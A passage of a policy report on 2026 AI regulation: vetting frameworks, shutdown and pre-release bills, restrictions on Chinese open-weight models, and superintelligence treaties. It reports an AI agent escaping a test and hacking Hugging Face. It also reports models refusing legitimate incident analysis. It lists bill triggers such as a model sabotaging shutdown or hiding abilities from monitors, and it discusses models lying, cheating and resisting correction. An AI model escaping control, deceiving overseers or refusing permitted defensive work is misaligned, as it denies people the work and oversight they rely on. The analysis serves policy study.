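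The framework also exempts open-weight models, according to three people interviewed for *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). At the time, these models were less capable than the best American closed ones, and many came from Chinese companies that were unlikely to submit them to the NSA. Still, the exemption is hard to defend as a policy against proliferation, because nobody can recall an open-weight model after release, whereas developers can still repair or withdraw the closed models that officials review. If the threshold stays at a fixed level of hacking ability, open models will exceed it some months after closed ones do, without any review.

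### Bills to shut down or block models

In July an AI agent running on OpenAI models broke out of an internal test and hacked the model repository Hugging Face. Days later the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill in Congress that would let the government shut down a dangerous model (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called the bill a "commonsense safeguard".

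The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would initially apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system whose training used more than $100 million of computing. They would have to be able to stop the system, suspend particular users and shut it down completely. The Department of Homeland Security could order any of these steps, in proportion to the danger, after one of the following incidents:

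- The model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It behaves in a way that nobody intended and kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of damage.
- It conceals its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown system.
- It escapes control, for example by pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Defying a shutdown order would cost up to $20 million a day. At that rate, a company earning the minimum $500 million a year from the system could lose that amount in 25 days.

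This procedure answers several complaints about the June order. Congress would define the grounds in public, the department would have to report each order to Congress, and a court could review it. But Lieu and Moran's bill would probably not have authorised the action against Fable 5, because it was written for models that get out of control and the Commerce Department was worried about people misusing one. A way around a model's safeguards counts as a listed incident only if something else follows, such as large unintended damage.

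The bill might not cover the attack on Hugging Face either, because it excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI said the agent escaped during an evaluation of its hacking skills. A court might decide that the exclusion no longer applied once the agent attacked a real company, but the drafters should clarify this, since developers test models' most dangerous abilities before release. Like SB 1047's shutdown duty, an order would not affect downloaded copies of an open-weight model, though officials would have to consider how a company distributes its weights when they update the bill's definitions each year.

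Republican senators John Thune, the majority leader, and Ted Cruz negotiated a bill with Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar to let the government act before a model is released. The bill would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The commerce secretary might also get the power to demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

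These terms resemble California's SB 1047, which also combined a duty of reasonable care with a ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. A national law would cover every American developer, wherever in the country it was based. But the senators' draft would also override state AI laws, so California, New York and Illinois could lose their existing safety rules in exchange for federal ones that might be weaker. Without a published text, nobody outside the talks could judge whether the exchange was worthwhile.

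The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test and verify their models. Anthropic pushed for public disclosure of risks and objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek or issue injunctions, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, a summary of reporting by Punchbowl News. The objection may be consistent with the company's support for blocking unsafe releases, because after June it had good reason to distrust an open-ended power in that department. The objection also shows that it is much harder to agree on who may block a model, and for how long, than on the principle of blocking unsafe ones.

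In September Semafor described the three senators' bill as the only one with a chance of passing before 2027, though some progressives wanted stricter measures, including a ban on superintelligent AI. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by 29 September and that it was unclear whether the senators would introduce a bill before the November election. The House bill's official record lists only its introduction on 23 July. Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so in December both proposals had only weeks left to pass.

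## Proposals to restrict open-weight models after Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that came close to the best American products. It published the weights on 27 July. The release set off weeks of debate among US officials about whether to ban Chinese open-weight models, but the review framework they presented in August exempted open-weight models. Most of the American AI industry opposed a ban, and by December the government had not imposed one.

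### Why Kimi K3 alarmed Washington

Within a day of its release, Kimi K3 overtook Anthropic's Fable 5 on a popular ranking of models that build web pages, a first for a Chinese model, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Govrin's *Who Seeds the Intelligence, Seeds the Rules* reports that the model also beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on several coding tests while costing about 40 per cent less.

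The price appealed to American businesses, some of which already used Chinese models. Airbnb, for example, runs its customer-service agent on Alibaba's Qwen. Officials worried that such companies would come to depend on Chinese technology, and that attackers would get a nearly first-rate model that nobody could monitor or withdraw.

Downloading the weights is free, but running a model this large is not. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 2,800 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip holds 80, so loading the model takes at least 35 chips. Renting them at $2 an hour each would cost $1,680 a day. An engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, that publishing weights changes little because most people lack the computing power to use them on a threatening scale. People with only a home computer do lack that power, but a criminal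 group could easily afford to rent the chips.

### What government testers found

On 23 July, four days before Moonshot published the weights, CAISI and Britain's AISI reported on Kimi K3's hacking ability. In AISI's simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. On 41 tasks that involved building exploits for real flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either kind of attack.

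The two institutes called their assessment preliminary. Moonshot's hosting of Kimi K3 limited which tests they could run, and their estimate of its overall hacking ability rests on the Chrome tasks alone. They switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Those models were then better at hacking than Kimi K3, but ordinary customers can't use them without safeguards, while anyone can use Kimi K3 as tested.

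Earlier Chinese models also had weak safeguards. When CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1-0528 in 2025 using openly malicious requests and a common jailbreak, the model complied with 94 per cent of the requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) was less critical, calling that model's safeguards and security "mixed".

Refusal rates matter less for open-weight models than this gap suggests, because a determined attacker can remove refusals from American open-weight models too. Other weaknesses harm the businesses that deploy a model. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* describes Chinese models as unusually vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the model reads. It also cites the security firm CrowdStrike, which found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write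 code with severe flaws when a prompt mentioned subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. CrowdStrike's result doesn't prove that anyone planted the flaws, but they are a problem for a company that ships the code even if they are unintentional.

### The distillation dispute

American officials also objected to how Chinese companies had built their models. In April 2026 the White House accused foreign groups, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar accusations earlier that year against companies including DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

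After Kimi K3 appeared, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable 5 and had used advanced American chips, some of them in Thailand. Moonshot denied distilling other companies' models. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted in Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*, thought the timing made it unlikely that Fable 5 had contributed much. His doubt seems reasonable, because Anthropic had switched Fable 5 off for 18 of the 34 days before Kimi K3's release, and a developer needs time to collect a model's answers, train on them and test the result. Moonshot could still have learned from older American models.

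On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA made a broader accusation against DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, describing distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy, according to CyberScoop. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the companies had allegedly collected billions of tokens from American models since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

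Billions of tokens are very little compared with the trillions needed to train a large model from scratch. Ten billion would be 0.05 per cent of 20 trillion. American answers therefore can't have supplied most of what these models learned, but they could still have been very useful late in training, when a small number of good worked examples can teach a model to reason through a problem or use software. They are also cheap, since ten billion tokens would cost $250,000 at $25 per million.

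Chinese officials have both denied the accusation and defended the practice. The Chinese embassy called the April claims "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. In talks in July, officials described distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026). The defence has some merit, since American companies routinely distil their own models and distillation is not illegal in itself. The dispute is about whether Chinese companies used false accounts and broke the terms of service to get answers from American models.

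According to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, Anthropic made copying its model harder in October by stopping customers from editing earlier messages in a conversation. Copiers had used such edits to extract the model's reasoning.

### What each restriction could achieve

Officials and outside experts proposed at least six kinds of restriction. Most would affect law-abiding American companies much more than attackers.

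| Measure | What it could stop | What it could not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on use or import | Open use by American businesses | Use by criminals and foreigners, or secret use of existing copies |
| Liability for hosts | Easy rental of Chinese models from American cloud companies | Use on private computers or foreign clouds |
| Blacklisting developers | Sales of American chips and technology to them | Downloads of their published models |
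| Safety tests for market access | Commercial use of models that fail | Misuse of failed models by people who have the weights |
| Limits on federal use | Direct risks to government systems | Use by private companies |
| Release in tiers | Publication of the most dangerous weights | Publication in countries without the rule |

*Test, Standardize, Restrict* describes how the Commerce Department could ban Chinese models under its programme for securing information technology, and cites two precedents. In 2024 the department prohibited antivirus software from one company, Kaspersky, because Russian law could force it to help Russian intelligence. In 2025 it prohibited a whole category, internet-connected vehicle technology from China and Russia. A ban on models could likewise apply to one company, Moonshot, or to every Chinese model that failed certain tests.

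Officials would also have to decide what counts as a Chinese model. JP Schnapper-Casteras, writing for the Atlantic Council, asks how a ban would treat a Chinese model that an American start-up has improved, or one that a company hosts in Europe. Such questions would come up often, because developers have published more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face, according to Cheung and Wang. A strict rule would cover American products only distantly derived from a Chinese model, while a loose one would let companies avoid the ban by slightly fine-tuning a Chinese model.

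In 2025 the White House considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for a breach, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*. Nobody can honestly guarantee the security of a model that even its developer doesn't fully understand, so most hosts would probably have dropped the models. Such a rule would affect Kimi K3 more than smaller models, because few companies own enough chips to run it themselves.

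Blacklisting a company usually means adding it to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts American exports to it. Z.ai has been on the list, under its former name Zhipu, since January 2025. It has since published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and the American coding products Cursor and Windsurf have used its models. Listing Moonshot would therefore do little to reduce downloads of its models unless it scared American customers away.

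Treasury sanctions, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened in July, could go further by forbidding Americans to deal with a company. Under Moonshot's licence, any business with annual revenue above $20 million must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot to offer Kimi K3 as a service. Sanctions could make that agreement illegal, so large American cloud companies could no longer offer the model without breaking either the sanctions or the licence.

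Limits on federal use are the easiest to impose, because the government can choose what it buys. Contracts could extend these limits to private firms, as they did with a federal guideline on protecting sensitive information, which defence contractors now have to follow. But *Test, Standardize, Restrict* points out that code written with a Chinese model at an ordinary start-up may later reach a defence contractor.

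Özcan and colleagues recommend tiered release, in which developers publish low-risk models freely and hold back those that testers find dangerous. If it works, dangerous models are never released, so nobody has to recall copies. However, an American law would bind only American developers, whose best open-weight models are weaker than the best Chinese ones, so it would do little good unless China applied similar limits.

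### The free-speech problem

A ban would also have to survive a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. In the 1990s the US government required a licence to export strong encryption software, including by publishing it online. A federal appeals court ruled in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999) that this was a prior restraint, a requirement to get official approval before publishing speech. The court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000) another appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code.

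The government could answer that programmers read source code to exchange ideas, but nobody can read 2.8 trillion weights. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court upheld an order that kept a website from posting a program for unlocking DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed. Weights seem closer to that program than to source code. But the Supreme Court has never ruled on weights, and researchers study them to learn how models work.

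A ban's legality would also depend on whether it targeted a product defect, such as being easy for attackers to hijack, or a point of view, such as denying the Tiananmen Square massacre. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda by post. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* proposes tests that would measure, among other things, a model's ideological alignment with a foreign adversary. The government could probably use that standard for its own purchases, but it would be a weak legal basis for a general ban.

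Supporters of a ban might cite *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a law banning TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The court relied mainly on the danger that China would collect Americans' data. An American company that runs Kimi K3 on its own computers sends no data to China, so the government would need a different argument.

Officials also suggested declaring an emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. That act does not let the president block imports of "informational materials", and in 2020 federal judges relied partly on this exception when they stopped Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. The Commerce Department's technology programme depends on the same act, so opponents could raise the exception against that programme too.

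### The case for restriction and the case for testing

*Test, Standardize, Restrict*, by a former head of AI diplomacy at the State Department, supports restricting Chinese open-weight models. It accepts that a model running on American hardware sends nothing to Beijing, but argues that businesses would still be relying on a system with hidden weaknesses and Chinese political views, and that cheap Chinese models would drive American open-weight developers out of the market. It opposes an immediate ban, which would look arbitrary to businesses and allies without published evidence. It proposes instead that the government test each Chinese model, publish the results, set standards and then restrict the models that fail.

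This plan would need little money. The essay estimates that CAISI could test models regularly for $60 million a year. Delays in publishing results have been a bigger problem than slow testing. CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but Commerce Department officials held back the results for months.

In November two House committees compared Chinese models with Huawei's network equipment. American carriers kept buying that equipment for years after Congress warned about it in 2012, because it was cheap and worked, and removing it later cost taxpayers billions of dollars. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which led their investigation, fears the same will happen with AI. The comparison is only partly convincing, because engineers have to visit every site to replace Huawei's equipment, while a company can often change models by editing its software.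 The warning applies best to companies that have fine-tuned a model on their own data and built products around it, since they would find it harder to switch.

*Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* argues for testing every highly capable model, whatever its origin, for risks of hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control. A model that passed could enter the American market, and regulators could withdraw it if they found a problem in later tests. China would have little basis for calling this unfair, since it already requires foreign and domestic developers to pass a government review before offering a model to the Chinese public. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed that an industry body run such tests under government supervision, as an industry body already does for American stockbrokers.

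Unlike a ban on Chinese models, a common standard would also cover American models, which can be dangerous too, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. Tech Policy Press also opposes a ban but sees no reason to exempt open-weight models from rules meant to reduce such risks.

A failed test would keep a model out of American products, but attackers could still download it. Testing would therefore help most if developers submitted models before publishing them and had a reason to fix the problems testers found. Moonshot might have such a reason, because it wants large American hosts to pay it. Z.ai has already accepted a two-week delay for outside checks on GLM-5.3.

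Regulators would also have to test what an open-weight model can do with its refusals removed. No one can yet reliably stop users from restoring suppressed abilities, so an open-weight model with serious biological knowledge might never pass. A neutral test could then effectively ban the most capable open-weight models from any country.

### The industry letter and other critics of a ban

On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and many other companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), an open letter against broad restrictions on open-weight models. In the letter, which doesn't mention China, they repeated the familiar points about cost, data control and competition. They admitted that nobody can control weights after release, but argued that attackers will use advanced AI regardless, so defenders need similarly capable models. They also argued that outside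 researchers make open models safer by finding their faults. The companies asked the government to avoid "premature restrictions" and to help start-ups and researchers get computing power.

Two days earlier, the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies had sent a similar letter. They cited Y Combinator's survey of its own network, in which nearly half of the start-up founders who responded used open-weight models in their products. The figure may not hold for businesses outside that network.

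The companies' best example was the attack on Hugging Face. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) recounts that Hugging Face's staff first asked Claude Opus and Fable to help analyse the intrusion, but the models refused much of the work because it resembled hacking. The staff then worked out what had happened with the help of a version of GLM-5.2 running on their own computers. A ban on Chinese models would have kept them from using it. Still, Anthropic could solve the same problem by giving approved security teams versions of its models that refuse less, so the case is a better argument for giving defenders access than for publishing every model.

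Brookings also compares a ban with America's high tariffs on Chinese electric cars. It argues that the tariffs gave Americans higher prices and less choice, while Chinese carmakers gained customers everywhere else. The comparison works well for the commercial side of the dispute, but it doesn't cover misuse, such as using a model to help attack a power grid, because electric cars don't pose a similar risk.

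Schnapper-Casteras wants the government to regulate "conduct, not code". It could prosecute people who use false accounts or steal trade secrets, limit access to chips, and prefer American models in its own purchases. He notes that Washington also considered strong encryption a threat in the 1990s but never banned it outright. Regulating conduct suits distillation, where the injured company can identify the accounts and the government can punish whoever opened them. It suits biological weapons much less, because prosecution after an epidemic would come too late.

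### Anthropic's refusal and the commercial interests

Anthropic did not sign the companies' letter, even after Google and OpenAI did. Some people accused it of wanting the government to remove its cheaper competitors. In a statement Anthropic published on 27 July, Dario Amodei replied that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open-weights models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also thought a ban would miss the people he worried about, because it would apply to legitimate American businesses, which are unlikely to include terrorists and criminals, and a hostile government could train a dangerous model in secret.

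Amodei agreed with much of the letter but disputed its claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He expected the opposite in biology, because a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while vaccines and treatments take years to distribute. He supported tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, rather than a ban. He conceded that the tests would have to be global to work, which means China would have to take part.

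Anthropic would gain from all of these measures, because the first two would hold back its Chinese competitors and the tests would burden smaller companies most. *Regulate, Don't Ban* suggests that a crackdown on distillation could become an indirect ban on Chinese models. But Amodei had published similar views months before Kimi K3 appeared, so he did not invent them in response to it.

The companies that signed also had money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run open-weight models, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out computers to run them. DoorDash, another signatory, uses Chinese models. Schnapper-Casteras is a partner at a venture capital firm that invests in AI.

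OpenAI's position was the least clear. It sells closed models and did not sign at first. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, had just argued that open-weight models discourage investment in frontier models, a claim the International Center for Law & Economics disputes. Anthropic's IPO in November suggests that open-weight models had not deterred investors. OpenAI may have signed partly to avoid the criticism that Anthropic was getting. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* describes public accusations from David Sacks and others.

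The main evidence of private lobbying for a ban comes from *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*. A source close to the administration told Axios that leading AI companies or their allies had approached it every three to five months with an idea for banning open-source models. Axios named neither the source nor the companies, so the account neither confirms nor refutes Amodei's statement. Sources also told Axios that in 2025 officials had considered blacklisting Chinese developers, publishing a security warning and using supply-chain rules against their models. Colleagues who wanted to avoid regulation stopped all of these plans, but some of those colleagues, including the adviser Sriram Krishnan, had left by July 2026.

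### China's own debate about openness

China has practical reasons to publish its models. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5 per cent of America's computing power. Publishing weights lets developers elsewhere improve Chinese models at their own expense, and helps Chinese chipmakers adapt their chips to those models. A product manager at Z.ai said his company also had to release open models to win American customers, because they would not trust a Chinese company's online service.

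The Chinese government has also considered restrictions. In early July the commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. Ten days later President Xi Jinping encouraged open source in a speech that also called for AI to remain secure and controllable. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) concludes that Beijing had not decided how to balance openness and control. He doubts that the government fears dissidents using open models, because it already watches the Chinese internet closely. He thinks a growing danger of cyberattacks on China could change its policy.

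Chinese legal scholars have proposed rules that resemble the stricter American ideas. At a court roundtable in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three tiers:

- Developers of basic open-source technology would only register it with the government.
- Frontier technology would need a security assessment and would be subject to export controls.
- Developers would generally keep technology that affects national security closed.

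Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models that nobody may publish, including any whose weights could help someone make parts of a biological or chemical weapon.

On 16 October, China's commerce ministry published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. They cover deploying certain models abroad but exempt online access, technology already public and most other AI, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Open-source exports would need only a simplified licence. The strictest rules would ban exports of the core technology behind models trained on sensitive national data and behind AI agents that serve defence, government or critical infrastructure, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

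In CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, Vivek Chilukuri treats the draft as a possible turn away from China's long support for open-weight models. The exemptions suggest a smaller change, and Moonshot released the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, while the ministry was still taking comments. But even a simplified licence would let officials stop a release before the weights became public. Beijing could then prevent a dangerous Chinese model from spreading at all, which Washington cannot do. It could also use this power to reserve the best models for its own army and companies.

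### What Washington had done by December

On 24 July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the administration seemed certain to blacklist some Chinese companies. By mid-October it had not blacklisted any over distillation, according to Zhou. Zhou describes a milder policy of limits on government purchases, technical defences against copying and support for American competitors.

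In November officials discussed requiring American companies to state on their websites whether they use Chinese models, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). The aim was to discourage use without provoking industry or Beijing. Such a rule would be easier to defend in court than a ban, because the government often requires companies to publish plain facts about their products. But customers would learn little from the disclosure unless they could also see how the model had performed in safety tests.

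Congress had moved no further towards a ban. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports that in September it advanced a bill to promote American open-weight models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026) reports that on 20 November the two House committees published their investigation, which criticised Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the owner of Cursor, for using Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee grouped its recommendations under five headings, starting with building an American alternative and finding out where companies use Chinese models, and a general ban was not among the headings. The committee also found that the United States had no open-weight model that matched the Chinese ones on both price and performance, so a ban would have left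 many American companies paying more for a closed model or using a weaker open one.

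## Proposals to pause or ban advanced AI, and international agreements

The disputes over Fable 5 and Kimi K3 were about who should have access to a powerful model. Some researchers and politicians think nobody, including the leading American companies, should build certain kinds of AI. They worry mainly that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost all intellectual work, might escape human control and kill or disempower everyone. If that danger is real, keeping such a system from terrorists or China would not be enough, and governments would have to limit its development everywhere.

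Proposals differ in how much AI development they would stop. A ban permanently forbids some kind of AI. A pause stops development until regulators or researchers have met some condition. A slowdown lets companies continue but limits how fast they advance. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that American politicians proposed all three in 2026 and that British legislators also sought a ban.

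### The case for a worldwide halt

The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a long pause, possibly lasting decades, until researchers can make superintelligence safe.

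Supporters of a pause or ban argue that developers do not know how to control what they are building. Engineers do not write a model's behaviour line by line, and nobody can yet read its weights well enough to know what goals it has. Current models sometimes lie to users or cheat on tasks despite developers' efforts to prevent this. A superintelligent system with the wrong goals could resist correction, so people might not get a second try.

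Scher and colleagues note that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 per cent, and argue that regulators in other fields act on risks hundreds of times less likely. These estimates are opinions about something that has never happened. Still, someone who thinks the chance is even 1 per cent has reason to give up a lot to avoid it, so the case for a halt depends largely on whether it would work.

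A halt in one country would not work for long. Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and Raschka later estimated the lag at about three months. If both countries stopped and nobody else did, another developer would probably reach the same point within a couple of years. A worldwide halt would also address the usual objection to withholding a single model, that a competitor will soon publish an equivalent.

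Supporters of a pause or ban reject waiting for clearer evidence because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. Once someone has trained a dangerous system, governments would have to control every computer that could run it, as well as those that could train another.

### What the draft treaty would limit

The treaty would limit the number of computing operations used in training. MIRI would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

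| Operations in a training run | Rule | Time needed on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval or monitoring | Up to 7.3 days |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval in advance, monitoring and approved methods only | 7.3 days to 2 years |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited, with possible exemptions | More than 2 years |

The upper limit is a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53 and below the roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations DeepSeek used to train V3. A stricter limit of 10²³ operations would apply to further training of models that existed before the treaty. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded 10²⁴ operations, many of them with published weights. Scher and colleagues accept that governments cannot stop people from using those models, but think governments can stop anyone from making large improvements to them.

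Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be on site and approve each monitored run in writing. The developer would have to show them its training code and data. The treaty's technical staff could exempt uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, even above the upper limit. The United States and China would initially control the treaty's executive council, where each would have a veto.

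To enforce the limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a facility that inspectors could visit. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters and would update the register at least every 90 days. Moving chips would normally require 14 days' notice and approval. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

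Private companies could keep their chips and continue running existing models. Inspectors would need regular physical access to data centres to check that they were not secretly training new ones. The chip-location checks discussed for export controls would not show what a chip was doing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that hardware able to report this securely might take two to five years to develop.

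### Whether a country could cheat

MIRI's authors expect intelligence agencies to find data centres with 10,000 H100s or more. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and think finding those below 100 could be quite difficult. Their own assumptions about chip speed show how much this matters:

| Hidden H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 117 days | 32 years |
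| 1,000 | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 | about 1 day | 117 days |

A country could therefore break the treaty's training limit with a cluster that inspectors might never find. But it could not easily hide a run of 10²⁶ operations, which is closer to the scale of recent frontier models. Inspection could work reasonably well as long as dangerous models need that much computing.

Better algorithms would steadily weaken this protection. Scher and colleagues assume that the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations when they wrote would need only 10²⁴ after about four years. At the sixfold rate that Ho and colleagues estimated a month later, the same drop would take about two years and seven months.

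For this reason, the treaty would also prohibit research that makes general AI models more capable or helps people evade inspection. Scher and colleagues call this regrettable but necessary. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews, informants and intelligence work. But an algorithm is much easier to hide than a data centre. A single invention, the transformer, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

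The research ban already looks harder to enforce than it did in November 2025. A year later METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, mostly because the company was using AI in its research. The treaty would leave existing models running, and a small group could use them to search for better algorithms. Scher and colleagues had warned that if models could substantially automate AI research, governments would have to control how people ran them as well as how they trained them, which would be more invasive.

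A country could also withdraw from the treaty openly. With 100,000 H100s, it could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 12 days, leaving others little time to respond. According to Scher and colleagues, destroying the world's AI chips and the factories that make them might extend the time to respond to a decade or more, but it would end the uses of AI that they want to preserve.

### Countries that refuse to join

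Treaty members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members. They would also need permission to sell non-members other chips made with 28-nanometre or finer technology, including the processors in ordinary phones and computers. Members would get security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

If a country outside the treaty tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and then use "other means" to disrupt the project, a phrase broad enough to include sabotage or military attack. The threat might deter a small country, but carrying it out against a nuclear power could cause the kind of catastrophe the treaty is meant to prevent. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips but might not be able to sign, could accept inspections under a separate arrangement, as it does for its nuclear facilities.

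MIRI concedes that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt these proposals. It also acknowledges that the United States would give up its lead in AI, that inspections could expose secrets, and that industry and financial markets would suffer. It therefore suggests starting with transparency and trust-building measures.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, two leading progressives, proposed a national law that combines a ban with a pause. It would bar anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence, which their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines as AI that matches or exceeds human ability across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

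The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had issued safety rules. Developers would then have to submit their plans before development and get approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the department could decide which systems counted as advanced and would have complete access to laboratories' computers and buildings. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison or a 10-year ban from the industry, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

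The bill's most serious drafting problem is that it also covers systems that fall short of superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that the bill prohibits developing, possessing, funding or deploying any system with even one of six "precursor" traits. These include the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, to help people design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive humans, and to get around restrictions to hack into computers.

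Existing models appear to have some of these traits. The bill's sponsors said when they announced it that current AI could hack into computers and automate research. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, but its wording could make leading products illegal at once, before the new department decides how dangerous they are.

The ban on possession could also reach people who have downloaded open-weight models. If a court found that GLM-5.3 has the hacking trait, for example, a hospital or university that kept a copy could be breaking the law. According to Reason, the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones, so a user who ignored published test results might be at risk of prosecution.

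Legislators could fix much of this by setting a measurable limit for each trait and giving people time to comply. A test could measure, for example, how much of a research project a model completes without human help. It is harder to say what level of automation makes loss of control likely, and a developer might not know that a model had exceeded the limit until after training it.

In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. Such a bill would target the process most likely to make AI progress uncontrollable. But the September bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and does not define it, and Anthropic's use of AI in its own research shows how hard it would be to separate banned self-improvement from ordinary software work.

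Several AI company employees endorsed the original bill. An Associated Press report, published in Fortune as *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), described it as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, when Democrats will hold the majority. Wilkins says it is unclear whether moderate Democrats would support it.

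### The employees' letter and a slower pace

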